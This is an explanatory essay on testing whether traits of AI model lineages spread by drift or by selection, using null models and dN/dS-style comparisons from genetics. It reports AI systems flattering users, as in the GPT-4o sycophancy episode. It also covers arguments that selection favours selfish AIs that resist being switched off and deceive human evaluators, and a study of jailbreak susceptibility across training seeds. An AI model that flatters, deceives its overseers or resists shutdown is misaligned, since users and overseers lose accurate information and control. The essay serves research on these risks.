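# Testing for drift and selection in AI model lineages

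## What do drift and selection mean for a family of AI models?

Population genetics studies how common inherited traits are in a population and why that changes from one generation to the next. Drift is change by chance alone, which happens because some members leave more copies than others even though no variant has an advantage. Selection is change that happens because variants with a certain trait are kept, copied or built upon more often than others, through people's choices or circumstances.

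AI developers usually retrain an older model, train a new one on text that an older one wrote, or reuse a procedure that worked before. The result is a model lineage, in which each model inherits something from an earlier one. Suppose each release of a chatbot flatters its users a little more than the one before. The increase might be drift, an accident of a few training runs. Or it might be selection, if developers and users preferred the more flattering versions, perhaps without noticing. Geneticists have statistical tests for distinguishing drift from selection in living things, but whether those tests would work on AI models is an open question. It matters most for dispositions (stable tendencies, such as flattery or risk-taking) that nobody measured when developers built the models.

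### Chance and advantage in a population of 100

In a hypothetical population of 100 members, 20 have variant A of an inherited trait and 80 have variant B. Variants are the alternative forms a trait can take, and geneticists call the presence of both forms a polymorphism. In each generation, 100 new members replace the old ones, and each new member copies a parent picked at random. Both variants are neutral, meaning that neither helps or harms the members that have it.

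On average, 20 of the new members will have A, but the count will be exactly 20 only about one time in ten, and 16 or 24 would be unsurprising. The next draw starts from the new count, which has no tendency to return to 20. *Structural Drift* explains that although the expected frequency never changes, random sampling eventually either eliminates A or leaves every member with it. Fixation is the state in which one variant has displaced all others.

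A has a 20% chance of reaching fixation. After enough generations, every living member descends from one of the original 100. Parents are picked blindly, so each of the 100 is equally likely to be that ancestor, and 20 of them had A. Sober (2024), in *Drift*, states the same rule for organisms with two copies of each gene, where each copy in a population of N individuals has a 1/(2N) chance of reaching fixation.

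Now let A have a small advantage. Fitness is the number of copies that a member with a given variant can expect to leave, and the selection coefficient s is the proportional difference in fitness between A and B. For a variant that starts at share p in a population of N, *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the chance of fixation as

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

With p at 20%, the formula yields these chances:

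| Advantage of variant A | 20 of 100 members | 200 of 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| −1% (a handicap) | 8% | under 0.1% |
| none | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 38% |
| 1% | 38% | 98% |
| 2% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 86% | over 99.9% |

In the small population, a 1% advantage nearly doubles A's chance of taking over, but A is still more likely to vanish. A variant with a 1% handicap takes over one time in thirteen. In the larger population, the same 1% difference almost entirely determines the outcome, because random fluctuations average out. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* shows that a variant fares just as a neutral one would when the population is much smaller than 1/s, where s is the size of the advantage or handicap. A developer who picks among a few dozen candidate models works with a very small population, so weak preferences may have no visible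 effect.

A test for selection begins with a null hypothesis, which the tester tries to show is false. Here the null hypothesis is neutrality, meaning that A and B have equal fitness. The tester checks whether the data would be very improbable under neutrality. Sober asks whether a null hypothesis deserves the benefit of the doubt. The figures in the table are a reason for caution, because a takeover by A has a probability of 20% under neutrality and 38% with a 1% advantage. Seeing one takeover therefore shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. On its own, one disposition that has become universal in one model family is very weak evidence either way. The tests need many variants, many lineages or many generations.

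### What AI models inherit

AI models inherit from one another most literally through their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps this inheritance for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Its family trees link a parent to each fine-tune (a version with further training), quantization (a compressed version), adapter (a small add-on) or merge. One tree, starting from IBM's granite-3.1, has 147 models over five generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about three million such recorded links. There is no comparable public record for closed commercial models.

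Data and model outputs form a second channel. Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in documented cases, over 98% of the data developers use to align leading models is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. Dispositions can pass through this data without being visible in the text. In subliminal learning, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes shows the same preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also transfer. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method, though earlier work also found it reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure is not public.

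A model can also inherit its training recipe, which includes the architecture, the mix of data, and the order and settings of training, so a model with entirely new weights can still be a descendant. A generation in each case is one step of inheritance, whether a retraining, a fine-tune or a new release.

Writers on AI often use "drift" for any gradual change. Laufer and colleagues, for instance, describe licences as drifting from restrictive towards permissive terms. A steady trend like this is nearly the opposite of what geneticists mean by drift.

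### Three conditions for selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection, none of which refers to genes. The population's members must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others (differential reproduction).

A population can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes toy programs that copied themselves and produced heritable variation, but at that stage the researchers had not yet observed any selection. A population without selection can still change, but only through drift or because new variants happen to be biased in one direction.

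*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the conditions to whole trained models and their lineages. Descendants inherit weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Developers modify what is inherited, so lineages differ. Reproduction is differential if better performance in deployment makes people more likely to keep a model, fine-tune it, distil it (train a successor on its outputs) or use it as the base for the next one. Dalla Riva treats the training of a single model as "developmental optimisation", a part of how a parent gives rise to its offspring, and not as evolution.

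Dalla Riva also distinguishes a model's training goal from the criteria people use to decide which lineages to keep. A language model trains to predict the next word or word fragment, while benchmarks, deployment and user preferences determine whether it has descendants. In one experiment, a population of very small models inherited different training recipes, which set the share of their training code that kept its brackets. Dalla Riva selected models by how much better they predicted valid code than code with scrambled brackets. Training included no labels for which code was valid. Over 25 generations, this selection changed the inherited recipe, raising the average share of code with brackets from 0.47 to 0.89.

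That was a laboratory population with a fixed criterion. Dalla Riva concedes that commercial markets fit the assumptions less well because their criteria for success keep changing. Engineers also fix faults they see, which improves models without selecting among existing variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) therefore distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned.

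### Why many people expect selection

Much of the current expectation that selection will shape AI systems comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). The paper argues that many different AI systems will exist, and that new ones will copy, imitate or learn from old ones. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt whatever works best, so some designs will spread and others will die out. Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation. This definition matters because usefulness is only one of the things that make a system spread. Appearing useful and being hard to switch off also help. People who reward a model for true statements can only reward what they believe to be true, which favours a model that tells them what they want to hear. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish,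 meaning that they promote their own propagation at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection but doubt that it will produce selfish systems. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders with foresight select for docility, as they did with dogs. They agree with Hendrycks about systems that reproduce on their own in open competition. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that controlled breeding can fail too, because breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the contrast between breeding and an open ecosystem useful but say that regulators cannot act on it without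 measurable thresholds.

Both sides in this exchange agree that selection can operate on AI systems, but they disagree about which traits it would favour. The three conditions cannot settle that disagreement. Even when a model family meets the conditions, showing that a particular trait spread through selection requires data from lineages.

### Three places where selection can act

Selection can act on outputs during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the possible answers as the population. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, put a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right 50% of the time,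 one in three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two in three runs did. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the rate of following wrong suggestions stayed near zero. The reward selected for deference when suggestions were right often enough, and chance determined which runs developed the habit.

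Developers also select from a population of finished models when they choose which ones to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before it released Llama 4.

After models are released, selection acts through which ones people use and copy. IBM's granite model had 18 direct descendants on Hugging Face, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Unequal numbers of descendants alone don't prove selection, because chance also produces them. Proving selection would require showing a link between a model's traits and its number of descendants.

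A single episode can involve all three. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The update then did well in small user trials, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. Someone who compared only the update with its predecessor would see more flattery but could not tell which stage had introduced it.

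Anyone who runs a test therefore has to say which population it concerns. Soubki and colleagues describe training with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, while Dalla Riva says that the equation does not apply inside a training run. These claims are compatible because Soubki and colleagues are describing a population of answers and Dalla Riva a population of models. If training had made every candidate model equally flattering, selection among answers would have been strong, but there would have been no selection for flattery among the candidates. Someone who studies releases would then count the effect of training as biased variation, which means that new variants lean one way before anyone chooses among them.

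### Dispositions that nobody measured

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process at the time. The people who approved the launch chose a model that users liked and unintentionally selected for flattery as well. Soubki and colleagues found the same pattern inside a network they trained on arithmetic word problems. Internal features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker, and features unrelated to correctness changed little.

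No developer can look up the decision that favoured a disposition of this kind, because nobody explicitly chose it. If the old models survive, researchers can still put the same questions to every generation and study the pattern in the answers. Suppose ten lineages descend from one parent and develop separately. Under drift, some become more flattering and others less, so their average stays near the parent's level while the gaps between them widen. If instead each developer keeps the version that users like best, and users like flattery, all ten should become more flattering for as long as the preference lasts and more flattering versions keep appearing.

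Discarding the run and training again can get rid of a disposition that arose by chance, but one that selection favours will tend to come back until the developer changes the criteria for choosing between models. A shared direction of change across lineages is not enough to show selection, because ten lineages that learn from the same flattering text would also move together, even if nobody ever preferred one model to another.

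## What would chance alone do to a model lineage?

If ten lineages all become more flattering, a tester who suspects selection must first work out how much of the change would have happened without it. This calculation of what the null hypothesis of neutrality predicts is called the null model. The standard version covers only one kind of chance, the accidents of copying from a finite sample. AI models are also subject to accidents of training and, more problematically, to changes that push every model the same way.

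### Resampling and the loss of diversity

The population of 100 in the earlier example followed the Wright–Fisher model from genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of size n from the one before. If a variant has share p in one generation, its share in the next has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

When there are many variants, it is easier to track their diversity, H = 1 − Σp², where p is each variant's share of the population. H is the probability that two random draws from the population are different variants. It is 0.32 when one variant has a 20% share and another has 80%, and zero when only one variant remains.

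On average, drift always reduces H. Suppose someone makes two random draws from the new generation. With probability 1/n both draws land on the same member, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two members that each copied a random parent, and these differ with a probability equal to the previous generation's H. The expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. After t generations it is

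E[H_t] = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t,

where H_0 is the diversity at the start. The table gives the share that remains on average.

| Sample size n | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

After 50 generations, a lineage with n = 200 still has about 78% of its diversity. A lineage with n = 20 has lost nearly all of its diversity, even though no variant was worse than any other.

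### Models trained on their parents' output

Retraining a model on its parent's output is the same process in its simplest form, as Gilestro shows with a minimal model of a learner. The parent's knowledge is a list of items, such as facts, capabilities or ways of behaving, each with a probability. The parent produces n samples, and the child's probabilities are the frequencies of the items in those samples. The simulations matched the Wright–Fisher formulas to within 0.5%.

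Here n is the size of the child's training sample, not the number of models. A lineage with only one model per generation can therefore still drift, because the drifting population is made up of the samples each child learns from. The candidate models a developer chooses among are a separate population.

Riis (2026) proves a similar result for public text in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. In the simplest case, a model that knows only word frequencies writes M new words in each generation, and these replace part of the existing text. If they replace all of it, word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher model exactly. A word with frequency p then has probability (1 − p)^M of being missing from the new text, and a missing word is lost permanently. For example, a word that makes up one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 10,000 words. If the new words replace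 only a tenth of the text, the variance in word frequencies per generation falls to a hundredth. Riis treats selection separately, as a filter on which generated texts get published.

Real networks copy inexactly, and when Gilestro put several through the same loop, they departed from the formula in opposite directions. The networks that generated sequences smoothed, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts and retained spurious variants. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and redraws them, sharpened instead by concentrating on its most common outputs. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations of training on its own drawings it could draw only one.

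Someone who applied the pure formula to the autoencoder would find rare variants disappearing too fast for drift and might wrongly conclude that something was selecting against them. With a smoothing network, they might miss real selection, because the network would keep reviving variants that selection was removing. Gilestro could reproduce each departure by adding one parameter to the copying step, so the null model can be corrected if someone has measured that parameter for the kind of network in question. The measurement would be harder for a disposition of a large language model, because the true distribution would not be known in advance, as it was in these experiments.

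### How a few real samples preserve diversity

A lineage that also receives fresh real data does not drift all the way to a single variant. Suppose each child learns from n samples of its parent's output and m samples from a real source whose diversity H* never changes. Gilestro derives the level at which the lineage's diversity settles:

H_eq = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²).

When real samples are a small minority, this is very nearly H* · 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. The diversity preserved therefore depends on the number of real samples per generation, not their share of the training set. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the child's other training samples number two hundred or two million.

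A larger inherited sample dilutes the real data but slows drift by the same proportion, so the effect of a fixed number of real items doesn't depend on the sample's size. Take two items from a child's training set of n inherited items and m real ones, and trace each back through the generations. At each step, the chance that both copy the same earlier item, and are therefore identical, is about 1/n. The chance that one of them came from the real source is about 2m/n. Making n ten times larger makes both events ten times rarer, so the odds between them stay at 2m to 1. Conservation biologists similarly recommend one migrant per generation for isolated animal populations, regardless of population size.

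However, overall diversity does not reliably predict whether one rare behaviour will survive. For a behaviour with frequency p, the chance that m real samples include at least one example is about 1 − e^(−mp). If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 samples, a developer needs about 10,000 real samples per generation for a 63% chance of including it. Survival also depends on which topics the real data cover. In Gilestro's simulation, about half of a topic's rare items survived when a fixed number of real samples all came from that topic, but only 7% survived when the same number was spread over ten topics.

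If a behaviour keeps the same frequency for many generations, when drift should have made it wander or vanish, developers may be protecting it, or outside data that contains the behaviour may be keeping it steady. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester needs to know how much outside data each generation received, and of what kind.

### Differences between runs of the same recipe

Chance also enters through training. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Sibling runs, which differ only in such random choices, show how far two models can diverge by chance alone.

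van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tasks hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs whose training error had spiked. The individual answers were much less stable. The siblings' agreement on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. So two siblings can earn the same mark and still disagree on many questions.

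Dispositions show a similar pattern. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the ten 410-million-parameter siblings two tests of social stereotyping. The siblings' overall scores had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points. But on one test, their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points, compared with 3.94 for the whole test.

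Some of that range is probably measurement error. If each answer varies independently, the score for a category with a twenty-fifth of a test's questions will have five times the spread of the score for the whole test. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspected that the large variance in their gender-bias results reflected unreliable tests more than real differences between models. A tester who wants to know how much a disposition varies by luck needs enough probes to distinguish real differences from measurement error.

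*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the effects of luck and data. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get round a model's safeguards.) The researchers built 150 models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two separate safety-training runs for each pretrained model. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The confidence intervals are wide, at 12–70% for the recipe and 16–59% for the pretraining run, but luck may well account for half of the differences. Fixing the seed does not remove this luck. When the researchers repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, tiny differences in how the processors carried out the calculations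 were enough to produce a model that resembled the original only slightly more than a run with a new seed did.

Fine-tuning also adds random variation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, in two models that they fine-tuned with three random seeds each. On average, the biases varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. An increase from 0.75 to 0.80 between that model and its successor would therefore need no explanation beyond chance.

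These accidents add up over generations only if later models inherit them. Two models that Chang and colleagues built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For two separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. A developer who keeps fine-tuning one set of weights therefore passes on that run's peculiarities and adds new ones. A developer who retrains from scratch with the same recipe mostly gets new accidents each time, so the releases will vary around a common average rather than drift away from it. Geneticists call the variance that one generation of reproduction adds without selection the mutational variance, and sibling runs are the obvious way to estimate it.

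It is unclear how well these estimates apply to the largest models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found that siblings first become more alike during training and then less alike. Larger models later converge again, but the smallest never do. Luck may therefore matter less at the scale of commercial models, at least for predicting the next word. Checking this would take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite ten sibling runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, each of which took about 15,000 processor-hours. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra says that small events early in training can permanently change how a model develops, and that outsiders very rarely see more than one run of a large model.

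### When every model changes in the same direction

The random changes considered so far have had no preferred direction, but many changes on Hugging Face do. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models (tags such as licence, language and task) and their model cards, the pages that document them. They found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

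Random copying errors would do the opposite and make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. Suppose each child's trait equals its parent's value plus a shift b, shared by all siblings, and an independent random error with variance σ². The average squared difference is then b² + σ² between parent and child and 2σ² between siblings. Without a shared shift, this squared difference is twice as large between siblings, because two random errors separate them instead of one. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if b² is larger than σ². Laufer and colleagues measured the overlap between texts rather than a single number, but the same logic applies.

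They also found that licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, and that the twenty most common licences could be ordered so that 84% of the changes went in the same direction. Tasks, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and a child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

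This is biased variation, and a null model that assumes no preferred direction doesn't account for it. If ten lineages each had an even chance of moving up or down, the probability that all ten would move the same way is 1 in 512. A tester who saw this could confidently and correctly reject undirected chance, but that would not establish selection. For example, about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software people use for fine-tuning. Such software puts the same text on every model it helps to make, including those that nobody downloads.

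Laufer and colleagues interpret the directed changes as responses to pressures from the environment, such as demand for English-language products. That may be correct for some traits. But they compared parents with their children, and evidence of selection would have to come from comparing parents that had many children with parents that had few. The Price equation keeps these two comparisons apart. In the form that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, the change in the average value of a trait z is

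Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

In the first term, f is the number of descendants a model leaves and f̄ is the average, so the term is positive if models with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term is the average difference between a parent's value z and its children's value z′, counting each parent once per child.

Four hypothetical models score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for flattery, an average of 5. In one scenario, each model has a single successor, and all the successors learn from the same flattering text, so each scores one point more than its parent. The average rises to 6 without any selection, and the whole increase belongs to the second term. In another scenario, the successors are exact copies, but the model that scored 4 has none and the one that scored 8 has two. The average again rises to 6, but the whole increase belongs to the first term. Even then, with only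 four models, developers could have favoured the flattering one by accident, and a null model has to quantify that possibility.

Models' behaviour, like their licence tags, can shift in a consistent direction without selection. In all ten sibling runs that Yahia and colleagues tested, the preference for stereotypes rose steeply early in training and then levelled off, although nobody had chosen among the runs. In two other models, that preference was generally stronger for stereotypes whose wording was more common in the training text.

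A better null model would include the shared shift. A tester could estimate b by training several successors without choosing among them and measuring how far they move on average. The tester would then check whether the line that developers kept moved further than that.

### If engineers design models, do models evolve?

The objection that variation is biased is one form of a broader objection, that engineers design AI models and so evolution is only a metaphor for how they change. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas engineers make large, deliberate changes and can plan for the results they want. A successor model may share little with its predecessor.

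Lewontin's conditions for selection can still hold when engineers design variants deliberately, because they require variants to differ but not to arise at random. The tests are less robust to deliberate design, because their null models depend on assumptions about how variants arise. If engineers deliberately reduce flattery in every new model, the resulting trend is neither drift nor selection among models, and a test that has only those two outcomes will misclassify it.

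Harris builds the theory around the fact that AI development is directed. In this model, AI systems write their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each one gets, which sets its fitness. A lineage moves along the branches of an endless tree of designs and never returns to one it has left, rather than mutating at random among a fixed set. Harris shows that without further assumptions, fitness need not rise. In the simplest counterexample, each program has exactly one possible successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Fitness does rise to the highest level within reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself.

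A program's long-run success depends on the quality of the successors its line produces. A popular design that writes poor successors will eventually lose to a less popular one that writes good ones, so counting a model's immediate descendants can mislead us about what selection favours. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of real capability, selection will favour both deception and capability.

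Harris's model, which replaces random mutation with directed descent, has limits as a basis for testing. Its programs do not communicate or adjust their designs to what people or other programs do. The model also calculates expected shares without random sampling from one generation to the next, so it contains no drift. A tester would have to add that sampling.

The design objection is weakest for dispositions that nobody measured. If an engineer works to improve a model's programming skills and the model also becomes more inclined to take risks, the engineer designed the first change but not the second. The second could come from chance variation in the training run, from the new training data, or from choosing the best programmer among several candidate models.

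### Does neutrality deserve to be the default?

Population geneticists have argued for decades about whether chance should be the default explanation. The neutral theory, which Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968, holds that most molecular differences between species arose by drift, and that variation within a species reflects a balance between drift and new mutations. A neutral model is only a calculation, so it can serve as a null hypothesis whether or not the theory is true.

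Fifty years later, Kern and Hahn (2018), in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, declared the theory overwhelmingly rejected. Kimura had argued that proteins changed too fast for selection to be responsible, but his calculation overstated the amount of protein-coding DNA about a hundredfold. In fruit flies, later studies attributed around half of all changes in protein sequence to positive selection. Kern and Hahn also point out that, in almost every species examined, regions of the genome with little recombination (the shuffling of DNA between chromosomes) have little variation. Selection would produce this pattern, because when it spreads a variant, the neighbouring DNA spreads too unless recombination separates them first. Kern and Hahn conclude that almost no part of any genome is free from the effects of selection.

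They nevertheless concede that researchers often have no usable alternative to a neutral null model. They point out that if selection were the null hypothesis, failing to reject it would not be evidence for selection. A neutral model is also easier to test. Once n is known, it makes a definite prediction that data can contradict, whereas someone who assumes selection can fit nearly any outcome by adjusting the strength and direction of the preference. Starting from neutrality also guards against assuming that whatever an AI model does must be useful to it. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of networks that classify images. These networks develop neurons that respond to only one kind of picture, such as cats, and the neurons look essential. But the networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming.

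Kern and Hahn's criticism applies especially to AI models. Developers usually copy a whole model at once, so there is no equivalent of recombination unless they merge it with another model. Every disposition in the chosen model spreads along with whatever it was chosen for. A disposition can therefore be neutral, in that nobody cares about it, and still spread entirely because of selection for something else.

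They also warn that neutral explanations can become too flexible. A geneticist who keeps adding migrations and population crashes to a model of a species' history can eventually explain away every trace of selection. Someone testing AI models could do the same by adding a smoothing parameter, a supply of outside data and a shared shift, then adjusting all three until the trend disappears. To prevent this, the tester can estimate all three from other models, such as sibling runs and successors that nobody selected, before looking at the lineage in dispute.

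## Can functional change be compared with neutral change?

Geneticists avoid some of the difficulty of building a null model by comparing two kinds of mutation in the same gene. Some mutations alter the protein that the gene encodes, and others, called silent mutations, leave it unchanged. Both kinds arise from the same copying errors over the same period. If the silent mutations are neutral, they accumulate at the rate chance alone produces, and a different rate for the other kind needs an explanation. Geneticists call this comparison the dN/dS ratio. To use it on AI models, a tester needs a neutral reference, a class of changes that doesn't affect which models people keep.

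### Silent and protein-changing mutations

A gene encodes the sequence of amino acids in a protein using three-letter units called codons. There are 64 possible codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. TTT and TTC both stand for phenylalanine, so a mutation from one to the other is synonymous. A mutation from GAG to GTG is nonsynonymous because it replaces glutamic acid with valine.

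Comparing raw counts would be misleading, because a random mutation is more likely to be nonsynonymous than synonymous. Geneticists therefore divide each count by the number of sites where that type of mutation could have occurred. In the codon TTT, any change to the first or second letter produces a different amino acid, so each of those letters is a nonsynonymous site. Of the three possible changes to the last letter, only the change to C is synonymous, so that letter counts as two-thirds of a nonsynonymous site and one-third of a synonymous one.

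Suppose a gene of 900 letters has 675 nonsynonymous sites and 225 synonymous ones, and two species differ in it by 27 nonsynonymous and 45 synonymous mutations. Then

dN = 27/675 = 0.04, dS = 45/225 = 0.20, and dN/dS = 0.2.

If protein-changing mutations had spread as freely as silent ones, there would be 135 of them. The shortfall of 108 suggests that selection removed about four-fifths of them. Geneticists also correct for letters that changed more than once, since a change from A to G and then to C looks like a single change. The simplest correction lowers the ratio here to about 0.18.

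As Hedge and Wilson (2016) explain in *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes*, a ratio below 1 indicates negative selection, which removes harmful changes. Under neutrality, the ratio should be near 1. A ratio above 1 indicates positive selection, which makes protein-changing mutations spread faster than silent ones. The table shows some of the 17 genes listed in a Macmillan textbook, with rates per site per billion years.

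| Gene | Nonsynonymous rate | Synonymous rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histone 3 | 0.00 | 6.38 | 0.00 |
| Insulin | 0.13 | 4.02 | 0.03 |
| β-Globin | 0.80 | 3.05 | 0.26 |
| Interferon γ | 2.79 | 8.59 | 0.32 |
| Interferon α1 | 1.41 | 3.53 | 0.40 |

All 17 synonymous rates lie within a factor of three of one another, while the nonsynonymous rates range from roughly zero to 2.79. Synonymous mutations are a useful baseline because their rate is fairly steady, but it is less certain that they are neutral. In 2022, researchers reported that most synonymous mutations in a set of yeast genes were far from neutral, though other geneticists have disputed this.

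### What an average can hide

None of the 17 genes has a ratio above 0.40, and ratios above 1 are rare in general. *Comparative analysis of protein coding sequences* covers 1,120 genes in humans, mice and pigs. Only four had an average ratio above 1, and only one of those significantly so.

Positive selection may still have acted on many of the others. Most parts of a protein cannot change without damage, and their low ratios pull down the average. If 95% of a gene's sites have a ratio of 0.1 and the remaining 5% have a ratio of 4, the average is about 0.3, which could also come from a gene in which selection only removes changes.

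*Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection* (Álvarez-Carretero, Kapli and Yang, 2023) analyses Mx, a gene that helps animals resist viruses. Across ten mammals and two birds, the gene's average ratio is 0.336. One statistical model that let the ratio vary between sites estimated it at 1.84 for 5.8% of them. The evidence for those sites is mixed, because in a more stringent test, including positively selected sites did not improve the model. The ratio also varied between lineages, from 1.17 for chickens to 0.29 for the rest of the tree. For ducks the estimate was infinite, which can happen when a lineage has too few synonymous mutations to divide by.

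Averaging over everything a model does would cause the same problem. Strong selection for flattery could be hidden in the average by thousands of behaviours that developers hold steady, such as correct spelling. Testing each behaviour separately avoids this, but some will then look selected by chance. Biologists face the same risk when they test many lineages, so Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues advise them to decide in advance which lineages to test, or to correct for the number of tests.

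The ratio is also harder to interpret when populations separated recently. Their differences include mildly harmful mutations that selection has not yet had time to remove, so, as Hedge and Wilson point out, the ratio is closer to 1 than it will be later. Two releases of a chatbot may be only one or two generations apart, in which case a ratio near 1 would be weak evidence of neutrality. This is one reason to use variation within a generation as a control, as the McDonald–Kreitman test does.

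### Weights have no separate sites

In the worked example, 72 of the gene's 900 letters had changed. Training, by contrast, adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, most of them by tiny amounts, so nearly all of them would differ between a parent and its fine-tune, even if the model's behaviour had barely changed. Models also have no equivalent of the codon table to show which changes are silent, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others.

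Some changes to the weights are silent for mathematical reasons. Hidden units are the intermediate calculations between a network's input and its output. If two units in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Rescaling is also silent in networks whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. For example, doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it does not change the network's output.

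Reordering a model's units is completely neutral, since nobody can prefer one of two models that always behave identically. But it doesn't happen at a useful rate. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and practically never swaps two units, so a tester would count no reorderings along a fine-tuned lineage. Training from scratch with a new seed scrambles the order completely, so the count reaches its maximum after one generation.

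Rescaling is a matter of degree, so a tester would have to measure it rather than count it. Its direction is also not random, because weight decay, a common training method that shrinks weights, tends to equalise the overall size of the weights into and out of each unit. Rescaling may not be neutral for a model's descendants, since two networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights can respond differently to the same further training.

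Researchers who evolve computer programs also lack fixed sites, so Hu (2010), in *Evolvability and Rate of Evolution in Evolutionary Computation*, classified changes by their effect on a program's output. Hu used genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly alters and recombines small programs and keeps the ones that perform best. The programs were 4,000 formulas with the target x⁵ − 2x³ + x. Each change replaced part of a formula, and Hu counted it as synonymous if the formula still gave the same results for 20 test inputs.

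Hu used a log of every attempted change in place of sites. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attempted changes alter a formula's results, and 40 of those survive selection, as do 50 of the 200 that don't alter the results. The survival rates are 5% and 25%, so the ratio is 0.2. Hu's version calculates the shares for each formula separately and adds them up. The ratio stayed below 1 in the run that Hu examined in detail. In further runs, it fell when selection was stricter, because fewer functional changes survived.

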